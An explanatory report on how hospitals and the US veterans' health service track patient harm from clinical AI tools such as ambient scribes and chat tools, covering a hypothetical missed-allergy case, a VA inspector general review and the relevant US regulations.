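# Monitoring AI clinical tools for patient safety, and who in a health system is responsible for it

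## How hospitals track harm, and why AI errors escape them

Clinical AI tools are software that uses machine learning or a language model and whose output can affect a patient's care, whether or not a regulator treats them as medical devices. Hospitals and clinics use them to predict which patients are about to get worse, read scans, write notes and answer clinicians' questions. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that about 40% of British general practitioners say they have used a tool that drafts their notes.

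Hospitals also have a much older system for learning from harm, in which staff report what went wrong, a safety team investigates, and the hospital makes changes. It developed around human mistakes and is poor at catching AI errors. This is a large part of why so few hospitals can say how often their AI tools contribute to harm.

### The tools and how they fail

A deterioration or sepsis score is a number that software recalculates through the day from a patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results. When the number crosses a limit, a nurse gets an alert. An image reader marks suspicious areas on a scan, such as a possible bleed on a head CT, so a radiologist opens that scan first. An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses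 wrong in NHS records*, put the number of scribes in use in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) at 27.

Clinicians use general-purpose chat tools, which are language-model assistants not built for clinical work. A doctor might paste a long discharge letter into Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and ask for a summary. The US veterans' health service gave its staff such tools without a formal way to track any harm the tools might cause.

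AI agents plan towards a goal, operate other software and adjust as results come in. In a Utah pilot, an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Under the plan in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. Five months of results appeared in May 2026, while doctors were still checking every case. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but the sample was small.

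Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale for this kind of independence, running from software that only supplies information to software that manages care adaptively. One of the scale's main boundaries is whether an action can go ahead without a person approving that particular case. They grade each task separately, so one product may need this approval for some tasks and not for others. There is little evidence about agents in ordinary care. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, found mostly technical tests and proofs of concept.

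Hallucination and drift are two ways AI tools can fail. A hallucination is AI output presented as fact that the source material does not support. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found an invented history of drug use in a medical letter. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time caused by changes in the patients, clinical practice, data or software. A sepsis score can drift when a hospital switches to a new laboratory test, even if nobody has changed how the score is calculated.

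### The ordinary reporting cycle

A patient safety event is an act, omission or failure in care that harmed or could have harmed a patient. If someone or something stops it before it does harm, it is a near miss, or close call. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of a nurse who hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed. He sees that they are not his and calls the nurse back.

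The reporting cycle starts when someone notices an event or near miss. Usually a nurse, pharmacist or doctor who was there reports it in the incident reporting system, the hospital's database of such events. Safety staff then classify the report by type and severity. Many American hospitals can use a shared set of categories, the Common Formats, in which an "incident" is an event that reached the patient, whether or not it caused harm, as ECRI's *Prevalence of Adverse Events* explains. If the event is serious, the hospital should do a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why it happened. The hospital then corrects the cause and shares the lesson with its own staff, and sometimes with a regulator or another outside body.

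In practice, information is lost at every step of this cycle, with or without AI. Voluntary reports capture only a fraction of events, and physicians mostly do not file them, according to AHRQ's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019). Hospitals also can't calculate rates of harm from these reports alone. For example, a hospital may learn of nine falls but not how many patients could have fallen.

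For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, US health department inspectors asked hospitals whether their own systems had recorded harm events the inspectors had already identified among Medicare patients. The patients were discharged in October 2018, years before language models were used on wards. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events, and that the inspectors could not tell for another 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm. Of the 48 captured events that inspectors had enough information to follow further, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the captured events to outside authorities and reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few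 Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

So an AI error enters a system that already loses about half of what it exists to find.

### One missing allergy

A hypothetical case shows what AI adds to those losses. A woman sees her family doctor about a cough. When the doctor asks about allergies, she says penicillin once made her throat swell. An ambient AI scribe drafts a summary of the visit that includes the cough, the examination and the plan but omits the allergy. The doctor reads the draft at the end of a full clinic, notices nothing wrong and signs it.

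Real scribes make this error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, then had AI reviewers try to refute every suspected error in the 565 resulting notes. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In one example, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. The overall rate is uncertain, because a more lenient instruction to the reviewers raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. There is stronger evidence that the errors themselves are real. Two clinicians checked separate samples, and one upheld 20 of 21 findings and the other 12 of 12.

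Doctors can miss errors when they review an AI scribe's draft note. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two scribes on scripted visits and found errors in 31 of 44 draft notes, most often omissions. To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember what is missing, possibly after seeing several other patients. A wrong statement can also be hard to spot because it can look normal. In slides that the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, put online, a clinician describes deciding with a patient to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," which would not look wrong to a reader who had not been in the room.

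If the doctor had noticed the error, it would have been a near miss, the kind of warning a safety team most wants. But the doctor would most likely have typed the allergy in and called the next patient without reporting it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 visits in a large US hospital system where physicians could comment on each draft inside the app. They commented on 467, or 0.93%. Of 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one user wrote 151 of the comments. Dai and colleagues warn against treating the lack of comments as evidence of safety, since physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

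Seven weeks later the woman arrives in an emergency department with pneumonia, too breathless to give a history. Another AI tool has condensed the signed summary into a few lines for the emergency team, and the allergy is missing there too. The doctor on duty prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin. The woman's throat swells, the team gives her adrenaline, and she recovers. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, describe how staff and software copy, summarise and code such an omission into later records.

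Somebody now has to connect the reaction to software in another building. Patients and families are often the first to spot harm, but the woman does not know that a scribe drafted her notes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year. Nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, no doubt in some cases because there was none. Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients, also heard several accounts of patients who read what went into their records and so caught errors that a professional had missed.

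The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) examined a sample of reports in Pennsylvania's statewide database and found very few that described AI as a cause. More often, AI had caught something, such as a finding on a scan that a person had missed. The few reports that did describe AI as a cause included misread images and a new monitoring program that produced so many notifications that staff reportedly found an urgent result late. However, the analysts could recognise AI only where the reporter had written "AI" or a product's name, and reporters may not know that AI was involved. An emergency nurse might, for example, accurately report an allergic reaction to amoxicillin in a patient with no known allergies on record, with nothing in the report pointing to AI. The low count is therefore about as consistent with AI seldom causing harm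 as with the harm being reported as something else.

Raj Ratwani, who leads safety research at the US hospital group MedStar Health, expects that staff will often blame something else when an AI tool causes a problem. At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani said this makes even a box on the reporting form for marking AI involvement "a weak solution".

The safety team classifies the report as an adverse drug reaction and closes it, because a first allergic reaction is a known risk of penicillin. Hospitals gave the federal inspectors much the same reason for not investigating harm events.

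A more curious investigator would pull the record, find no allergy in the visit summary and conclude that the patient had never mentioned one. Hospitals found over half of the events they captured in the inspectors' sample by reviewing medical records, but with a scribe error the record itself is wrong, and there is nothing to check it against unless the clinic kept the recording.

Now suppose the cause was an update. Three weeks before the visit, the vendor changed the scribe to write shorter summaries, and the new version often drops allergy answers when the visit is about something else. Nobody at the clinic noticed the change. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that frequent updates can alter a tool's risks. Users may also be unable to tell one version from another. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes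 they tested.

A tired doctor who forgets to write down an allergy endangers one patient, but the faulty update leaves the same gap in thousands of summaries, in every clinic that uses the product. Fox and colleagues found a smaller cluster of repeated errors. In 22 separate consultations, one scribe left out the diagnosis the doctor had stated, and it did so in both of its note formats. None of the errors in that cluster came from the other two products. In the invented case, most of the affected patients will never receive penicillin, and the few who react will turn up in different hospitals, months apart, so each report will look like an isolated bad reaction.

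### Approval, performance and harm

The clinic in this story may have been careful. A committee may have reviewed the scribe before the clinic bought it, and the clinic may check a sample of notes every quarter. Health systems often count these checks as safety monitoring, but tracking patient safety events is a separate task. It means finding out what happened to particular patients and whether the tool played a part. Approval before use establishes whether a tool is good enough to start with, given the evidence at the time. Performance measurement shows how often the output is right once the tool is running. Joyce and colleagues list these three tasks separately, as does the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, in its *AI Governance*.

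Harm can go untracked even when performance figures are good. Medical Economics (2026) reported on a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. In a sample of 356 notes, 94.7% were free of significant errors. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the pilot's notes contained a significant error, but the percentage doesn't show which patients those notes belong to or whether anyone acted on them.

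Event tracking starts with what happened to the patient. In the ten-week study behind *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reviewers assessed 12 patient safety reports for whether care had fallen short, how severe the event was, and whether the AI tool had contributed to the harm or could have reduced it. They found three cases in which the tool failed to prevent harm and none in which its advice created a new risk. Twelve reports are far too few to estimate a rate, and reviewers can only judge events that somebody reports. But they considered AI's role in all 12, which nobody did for the report on the woman's reaction.

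AHRQ advises hospitals to start by defining what counts as an AI-related safety event. The missing allergy shows how much depends on that definition. A health system has to decide whether to track only the injury or also the tool's version, its output and any correction a doctor makes without telling anyone. Those who could do the tracking include the vendor, the clinician who signs, the safety team, the committee that approved the tool and a national body that sees reports from many hospitals. The family doctor at least read the draft, but in a pilot like Utah's, this kind of review is meant to stop after a set number of patients. Something else then has to catch the errors a reader might have caught.

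## The US veterans' health service: AI chat tools without safety tracking

On 15 September 2025 a member of Congress asked Charles Worthington, then chief AI officer of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), how VA would measure the accuracy of its AI tools. He answered that VA was recording every AI use and its owner so that colleagues in the health service could follow up. He thought the health service was "particularly well designed to monitor for those sorts of things" because it already did this for the rest of its work. The exchange appears in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

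He had some reason to be confident, because the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics, has a national patient safety centre and an incident reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. But a month after the hearing, VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's watchdog, began reviewing AI chat tools in clinical work. It found that VHA had no way to identify patient safety events that these tools might be causing.

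### The review

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT (which VA built) and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allows them to use both with patient information. A clinician pastes in clinical information with a prompt, which is an instruction such as "turn this transcript into a visit note." The tool returns text that the clinician can use in making a decision or copy into the patient's record.

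The inspectors started on 14 October 2025 and lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown. By 10 December they had learned enough to issue a warning before finishing the review. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum published on 15 January, warned the head of VHA that the agency had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors made no recommendations at that stage. Interviews ended on 2 February, and the full findings were published on 11 June as VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

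The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and in VA's technology office. They looked at activity on two staff discussion sites, sorted a collection of prompts and searched the incident reporting system. They list no interviews with ward or clinic staff. They did not test the chat tools or check AI-drafted notes against what patients had said.

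The team itself used Copilot Chat to go through transcripts and documents. Colleagues reviewed and evaluated the prompts beforehand, and the team checked the output against the originals. Nobody at VA centrally reviewed and evaluated the prompts that clinicians were using on patients' information.

### What staff used the tools for

VA cannot measure how widely clinicians use the chat tools. MeriTalk reports that VA counted more than 95,000 users of VA GPT in its 2025 list of AI uses, but that figure covers every kind of work. As a rough sign of interest, the inspectors reported that 10,997 people were active on one of the two discussion sites over 90 days and 4,835 on the other. Some news outlets then reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that these outlets added the two numbers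 together, which would count anyone active on both sites twice and wouldn't measure use in patient care.

Two VHA employees built an app for colleagues to share prompts for VA GPT and Copilot Chat, and VA OIG found 135 prompts in it. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other purposes.

Staff chose what to upload, so these numbers can't show what share of all chat use is clinical. A prompt in the app may have had one user or thousands. But the collection shows that staff saw the tools as a way to write medical records, and were comfortable enough with this to share their prompts.

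VA's AI teams had little reason to be surprised, since they ran regular presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT. Yet MeriTalk reports that the 2025 list describes VA GPT as a chat interface that helps employees with administrative tasks.

### Two ways to write the same note

VHA was also piloting an ambient scribe, Ambient AI Scribe. VA classed it as "high-impact", a federal label for AI that can significantly affect people's health or safety. Agencies must apply a minimum set of safeguards to AI with this label. For the scribe, these include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training and extra human oversight. Clinicians can also rate individual notes or add written comments, and this feedback goes to the vendor, Abridge, and to VA's contract team, according to Becker's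 Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*.

VA did not label the chat tools high-impact, so it did not have to apply the same safeguards to them. VA OIG pointed out that most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe.

Suppose two VA doctors have the same conversation with the same patient, who is allergic to penicillin. One uses the scribe, and the other pastes a transcript into VA GPT and asks for a note. Both drafts omit the allergy. The first doctor can flag the omission from inside the note, and the comment reaches people who can see whether other doctors have reported the same problem. The second doctor can correct the draft but has no such channel for reporting the error. If the second doctor misses the omission and pastes the draft into the record, nothing distinguishes it from a note the doctor typed.

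The scribe's safeguards have limits too. Dai and colleagues found that few physicians in another health system commented on drafts, even when the app let them. If a scribe error injured a veteran, the report would go into the same incident system as other reports, and that system had no category for AI. VA monitored the scribe's performance because of its high-impact label, but the label did not ensure that anyone would connect a patient's injury to the scribe.

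Whether a tool is labeled high-impact also depends on how the agency describes it. VA listed 367 AI uses for 2025 and classed 215 as high-impact and 152 as not, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). VA put nothing in a third category, for uses that an agency first presumes to be high-impact and then decides are not, so it did not record the chat tools as borderline. If an agency lists a chat tool as office software, it may never consider what happens when a doctor uses it to write a note.

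### Who was supposed to be watching

Four bodies had a part in this, and one of them sits outside VA.

| Body | Where it sits | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Institute | VHA's Digital Health Office | Promoted and supported clinical use of the chat tools with training, tip sheets and a discussion site |
| Chief AI Officer's team | VA's Office of Information and Technology | Did similar support work and hosted the site with the prompt-sharing app |
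| National Center for Patient Safety | VHA | Oversees VHA's patient safety programmes, together with the quality management office |
| Defense Health Agency | Department of Defense | Shares the incident reporting system with VHA |

The National AI Institute and the Chief AI Officer's team led VA's work on AI in health care through what VA OIG called an informal collaboration. The institute had three staff. Regional and local offices could develop or buy their own AI. They might consult the two teams but did not need formal approval.

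Neither team coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools for clinical use. The centre's lead on AI told the inspectors that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness". The lead reported meeting once with the Digital Health Office about AI and said that further attempts to connect never produced a joint working group. This is one side's account, but the inspectors also found a lack of coordination after interviewing leaders on both sides.

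VHA records errors and close calls in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system. Whoever enters a report picks a cause from a drop-down list, which did not include AI. The safety centre had noticed this gap before the inspectors arrived, and in 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list. The two organisations had not made a formal decision by the time of the review.

### A search that found nothing

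The inspectors searched the reporting system for any mention of AI and found none. They do not say which terms they searched for or which years they covered, so the result is hard to interpret precisely.

Even so, a count of zero is strange. VA's own 2025 count listed 138 AI uses in operation, including a device that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. Pennsylvania's database held some reports that mentioned AI, though few identified it as a cause. A system as large as VHA's should have some reports that mention AI without linking it to harm. The most likely explanation is that staff leave the tool's role out of their reports.

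The safety centre's AI lead similarly explained that a patient safety manager may file an event under its outcome, such as a medication error, and never identify the chat tool behind it. "It's very tricky," the lead told the inspectors. "We don't have the best answer yet."

VHA also could not pull a few hundred notes that clinicians had drafted with a chat tool and check what happened to those patients, because VA has no way to identify records that staff created with AI. As a result, it could not count the events in which a chat tool played a part or the notes the tools had helped to write.

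VA OIG reported no patient injuries from the chat tools. It found that safety tracking was missing but did not try to measure harm, so the tools may have caused many undetected injuries or none. The published error rates it cited for AI-written clinical documentation came from a study outside VA, not from VA GPT or Copilot Chat.

### Why VA's leaders chose speed

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines, and they stressed the individual user's responsibility. The comparison has some merit, because doctors often look things up online, sometimes find wrong answers, and remain responsible for the treatment they choose. Hospitals do not usually run a safety programme for web searches. A VA official made the same argument to Nextgov/FCW after the January memorandum, saying that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the care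 decisions.

Delay also has drawbacks. In its AI strategy, VA (2025) estimated that the VA GPT pilot saved each user about ten hours a month, at a cost of $1.25. Such figures rest at least partly on surveys of users, who may overestimate the time saved, but even half the saving would be well worth the money. Withholding the approved tools also might not keep AI out of the clinic, since a doctor can open a public chatbot on a phone.

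The leaders said they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. There is a case for this choice, because nobody can test in advance every task that staff might give a chat tool. The scribe, by contrast, has one main task, so VA can test how well it performs.

VA's leaders were also following White House policy. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation". One VA AI leader took this to mean cutting needless oversight and trying to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG agreed that this view was consistent with the policy.

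The inspectors nonetheless called the search-engine analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool turns its sources into new text, such as a visit note. This matters for safety because a drafted note, unlike a web page, can become part of the patient's record that the next doctor relies on. The comparison was also odd because neither chat tool could search the web at the time of the review. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can, but that doesn't affect the argument about notes.

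The White House policy also requires agencies to manage risk in proportion to the harm they can anticipate. VA had anticipated some harm, warning in its 2023 guidance on generative AI of "new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' privacy and safety. The inspectors were concerned that leaders had followed the policy's instruction to cut barriers without recognising that staff were using the tools for high-impact work.

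The inspectors' argument is more persuasive, at least on tracking. The lowest reasonable level for checking a note is probably the doctor who was in the room. But even a careful doctor cannot know whether the same prompt has left allergies out of notes in 40 other clinics, and so cannot manage that part of the risk. VA could have kept quick access to the tools while adding AI to the list of causes and asking staff to mark notes they had drafted with a chat tool. Neither step would have required testing every prompt first.

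### Recommendations and progress

VA OIG made three recommendations to VHA's head, the Under Secretary for Health. The first was to review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks. The second was to assess whether VHA should adapt the safeguards it applies to tools like the scribe. The third was to add AI risk monitoring to existing patient safety programmes and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

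VHA accepted the second and third recommendations. It accepted the first only "in principle" and did not explain why. It set a target date of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the January warning.

For the first recommendation, a working group co-chaired by the National AI Institute and the Chief AI Office will write guidance on clinical use. VHA says the guidance will cover testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, staff responsibilities and penalties for inappropriate use. The penalties may work against the third recommendation, because a nurse who could face punishment for misusing VA GPT has good reason to leave it out of an incident report.

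The second recommendation asks only for an evaluation, so VHA could meet it by evaluating the chat tools and concluding that they need nothing more. VHA promised further that its guidance would ensure general-purpose tools go through initial and continuing quality checks when staff use them in clinical work, but it did not commit to classifying them as high-impact.

Work on the third had begun before the final report. After the January memorandum, VA's AI leaders gave the safety centre a place on VHA's AI Assessment Subcommittee. The centre and the AI teams plan to agree a standard definition of an AI patient safety error. The centre also intends to encourage staff to report such events, and it wants AI's contribution to be recognised in root cause analyses. It has supplied safety information that VA is including in support materials for new generative AI products.

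The centre will also work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system. This is the most concrete change so far, and it should make AI events much easier to find when the reporter knows that a tool was involved. It won't help when the reporter doesn't know, as in the emergency department that treated the woman whose allergy was left out. Staff there would have needed a way to tell that a chat tool had drafted the note. VHA's plans mention "transparency mechanisms", which could include labels on AI-written text, but VHA has not committed to labels.

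Public sources show little progress since June. In July, VA OIG still listed all three recommendations as open, which is unsurprising so soon after the report. FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure* reported that John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed VHA's response, resigned that month. Worthington had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times.

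VA has meanwhile kept expanding its use of AI. In September, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the department was seeking an enterprise contract for the scribe this year. The same month, the acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, said that VA would soon introduce more AI tools, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. McManus said VA works to ensure that the benefits of anything it deploys "dramatically outweigh the risks", and that not deploying technology also carries a risk. On the current timetable, staff could receive some of the new tools before they receive the guidance on clinical use.

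## What laws, regulators and accreditors require

No US federal law specifically requires hospitals to count the patient safety events that AI contributed to. Hospitals have a general duty to track harm, medical device makers must report serious injuries, and federal agencies such as the VA have their own rules for AI. Most of the guidance on AI in ordinary hospitals is voluntary. England and the European Union put more duties on the organisations that use the tools, although the EU's AI duties won't apply to most clinical AI until August 2028.

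The general duty comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A hospital that wants Medicare payments must track medical errors and adverse events, analyse their causes and act to prevent a repeat. A hospital that persistently fails to do this can lose those payments, and few American hospitals could survive without them. But a hospital can meet this duty without recording that an AI tool contributed to an event. The duty does not apply to independent family doctors' practices, such as the one that signed a note omitting the penicillin allergy.

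### Reporting harm from medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. With some exceptions, software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, both the maker and the hospital have to report the event.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
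|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | The maker, or FDA if the hospital does not know who made the device | 10 working days |

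An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The deadline runs from when the maker or hospital learns of information that reasonably suggests the device played a part. Hospitals must also keep written procedures for this reporting and send FDA a yearly summary. The same duties apply to nursing homes and outpatient surgery centres, but not to doctors' offices. Failing to report breaks federal device law, and FDA can respond with a warning letter, court action or a fine.

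Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that injured nobody. If an AI tool misses a bleed on a head CT and the radiologist finds it in time, the hospital can report the error to FDA or the maker voluntarily. The maker must report the error if it learns of it and a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm, but it may never find out. Hospitals' own incident systems also tend to fail to capture near misses like this.

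The reporting duty also depends on someone suspecting that the device was at fault. If a hospital records an AI error as an ordinary delayed diagnosis, it has no reason to start the ten-day reporting period.

### When decision support counts as a device

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the conditions. To qualify, the software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a monitoring system. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about care. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

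Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that reads a patient's kidney results and suggests a lower drug dose might qualify for the exemption if it shows the doctor the results and the dosing rule behind the suggestion.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that FDA revised on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows software makers when to expect enforcement. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote. For example, software could lose the exemption for giving only one recommendation. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

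FDA's commissioner said the revision was meant to promote innovation in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, and that FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

Sepsis scores are harder to classify. FDA's guidance treats time-critical alarms as devices because a nurse responding to one has little time to review the reasoning behind it. The agency authorised a sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024, but by then hospitals had spent years using sepsis scores without FDA authorisation that were built into their record software. A vendor that does not consider its score a device has no reason to set up device reporting for it, and a hospital using that score is unlikely to file a device report.

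Many documentation tools fall outside FDA's authority, as Joyce and colleagues point out, and so do most ambient scribes. A scribe that also suggested diagnoses could fall within it. A general-purpose chat tool normally falls outside because its maker does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and it does not become a device when a doctor uses it to choose a drug.

The exemption depends on independent human review, so an autonomous agent cannot qualify, because no professional looks at each case before the output takes effect. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, says that FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated tools with no physician in the loop. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it assumes that physicians catch the errors the other tools make, and doctors often miss errors made by AI scribes.

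FDA has not settled how it will regulate devices that use generative AI. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, including how to detect drift. In October 2026 the American Hospital Association was still sending the agency recommendations on possible frameworks, according to AHA News (2026).

### Discrimination and transparency

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies whether or not a tool is a medical device. It bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and so covers nearly all hospitals and most doctors. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate.

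The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including a paper chart, so it covers a sepsis score that uses the patient's age. It could also cover a chat tool if a doctor enters a patient's age and sex and asks for a likely diagnosis. It may not cover an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

The duty lasts as long as the organisation uses the tool, but it covers only discrimination, not errors in general. An organisation whose AI scribe omitted allergies equally often for all patients would not breach it. The rule does not require hospitals to report events. The health department's civil rights office investigates complaints and can demand changes, and an organisation that refuses to comply can lose federal funds. Patients can also sue.

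To judge whether a tool might discriminate or has started to drift, a hospital needs to know how the vendor built and tested it. A federal rule has required some vendors to provide this information since January 2025, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

A rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software, applies to developers that supply predictive tools with their certified software. They must give users 31 facts about each tool, including who funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how they will monitor it. They must also manage the tool's risks. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) defines these tools broadly enough to include sepsis scores and software that generates clinical notes. A developer that does not comply could lose its certification.

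ONC's deregulation rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its programme's 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In October 2026 it settled on removing 14, which *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes as a significant retreat. It still dropped the AI facts, as proposed.

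ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the discrimination rule. It expects the whole HTI-5 rule to save $1.55 billion, though much of that is unrelated to AI.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of commenters opposed ONC's removal of information about AI tools. Some pointed out that the information was mainly useful to the people who buy, approve and monitor the tools. They have the better argument, because the committee that bought a sepsis score has reason to read about its training data even if a nurse on a night shift does not. FDA does not review many of these tools, and the discrimination rule is hard to follow without this kind of information.

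From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests requiring them at purchase and with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

State laws add duties that vary widely. Texas, for example, has since September 2025 required individual practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. The state can fine violators. But practitioners do not have to report errors they find in the review, so a doctor could correct the same omission every day without the vendor or the clinic learning of it.

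### Federal agencies

White House memorandum M-25-21, which VA's leaders cited as a reason to move quickly, also contains the most detailed binding rules on AI monitoring in American health care. The rules apply to federal agencies, including those that run hospitals, but not to private hospitals or directly to vendors.

The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to give each high-impact use the safeguards that VA's scribe requires, including monitoring for harmful effects after deployment. They also had to have a way to limit harm if the tool failed, give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

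An agency that cannot do this must stop using the tool until it can, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. There are no fines, and the memorandum does not require agencies to link this monitoring to patient safety reporting.

Much depends on the words "principal basis". An agency can argue that a chat tool's draft is never the principal basis for care, because a doctor reads it and decides. This argument is weaker for AI-written notes than for AI advice. A doctor can check a chat tool's answer about a drug against other sources, but an emergency doctor reading an AI-written history may have no other source.

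### The Joint Commission's guidance

For private hospitals, the most detailed American advice comes from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others. In September 2025 they published Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It covers clinical and administrative tools, whether or not they are medical devices, and has seven elements:

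1. AI policies and governance: a formal group, including people with suitable technical expertise, oversees AI tools. The hospital's board hears regularly about their use, results and possible adverse events.
2. Patient privacy and transparency: the hospital protects patients' data, tells patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtains consent where relevant.
3. Data security and use: the hospital encrypts patient data, restricts access to it, and limits what vendors may do with it.
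4. Ongoing quality monitoring: the hospital tests tools after deployment as well as before, and names who is responsible for this.
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events: the hospital shares AI-related events with an independent organisation without identifying itself or the patient.
6. Risk and bias assessment: the hospital asks vendors about known risks and checks whether the tool works for its own patients.
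7. Education and training: staff learn what each tool is for, how to use it and where it can fail.

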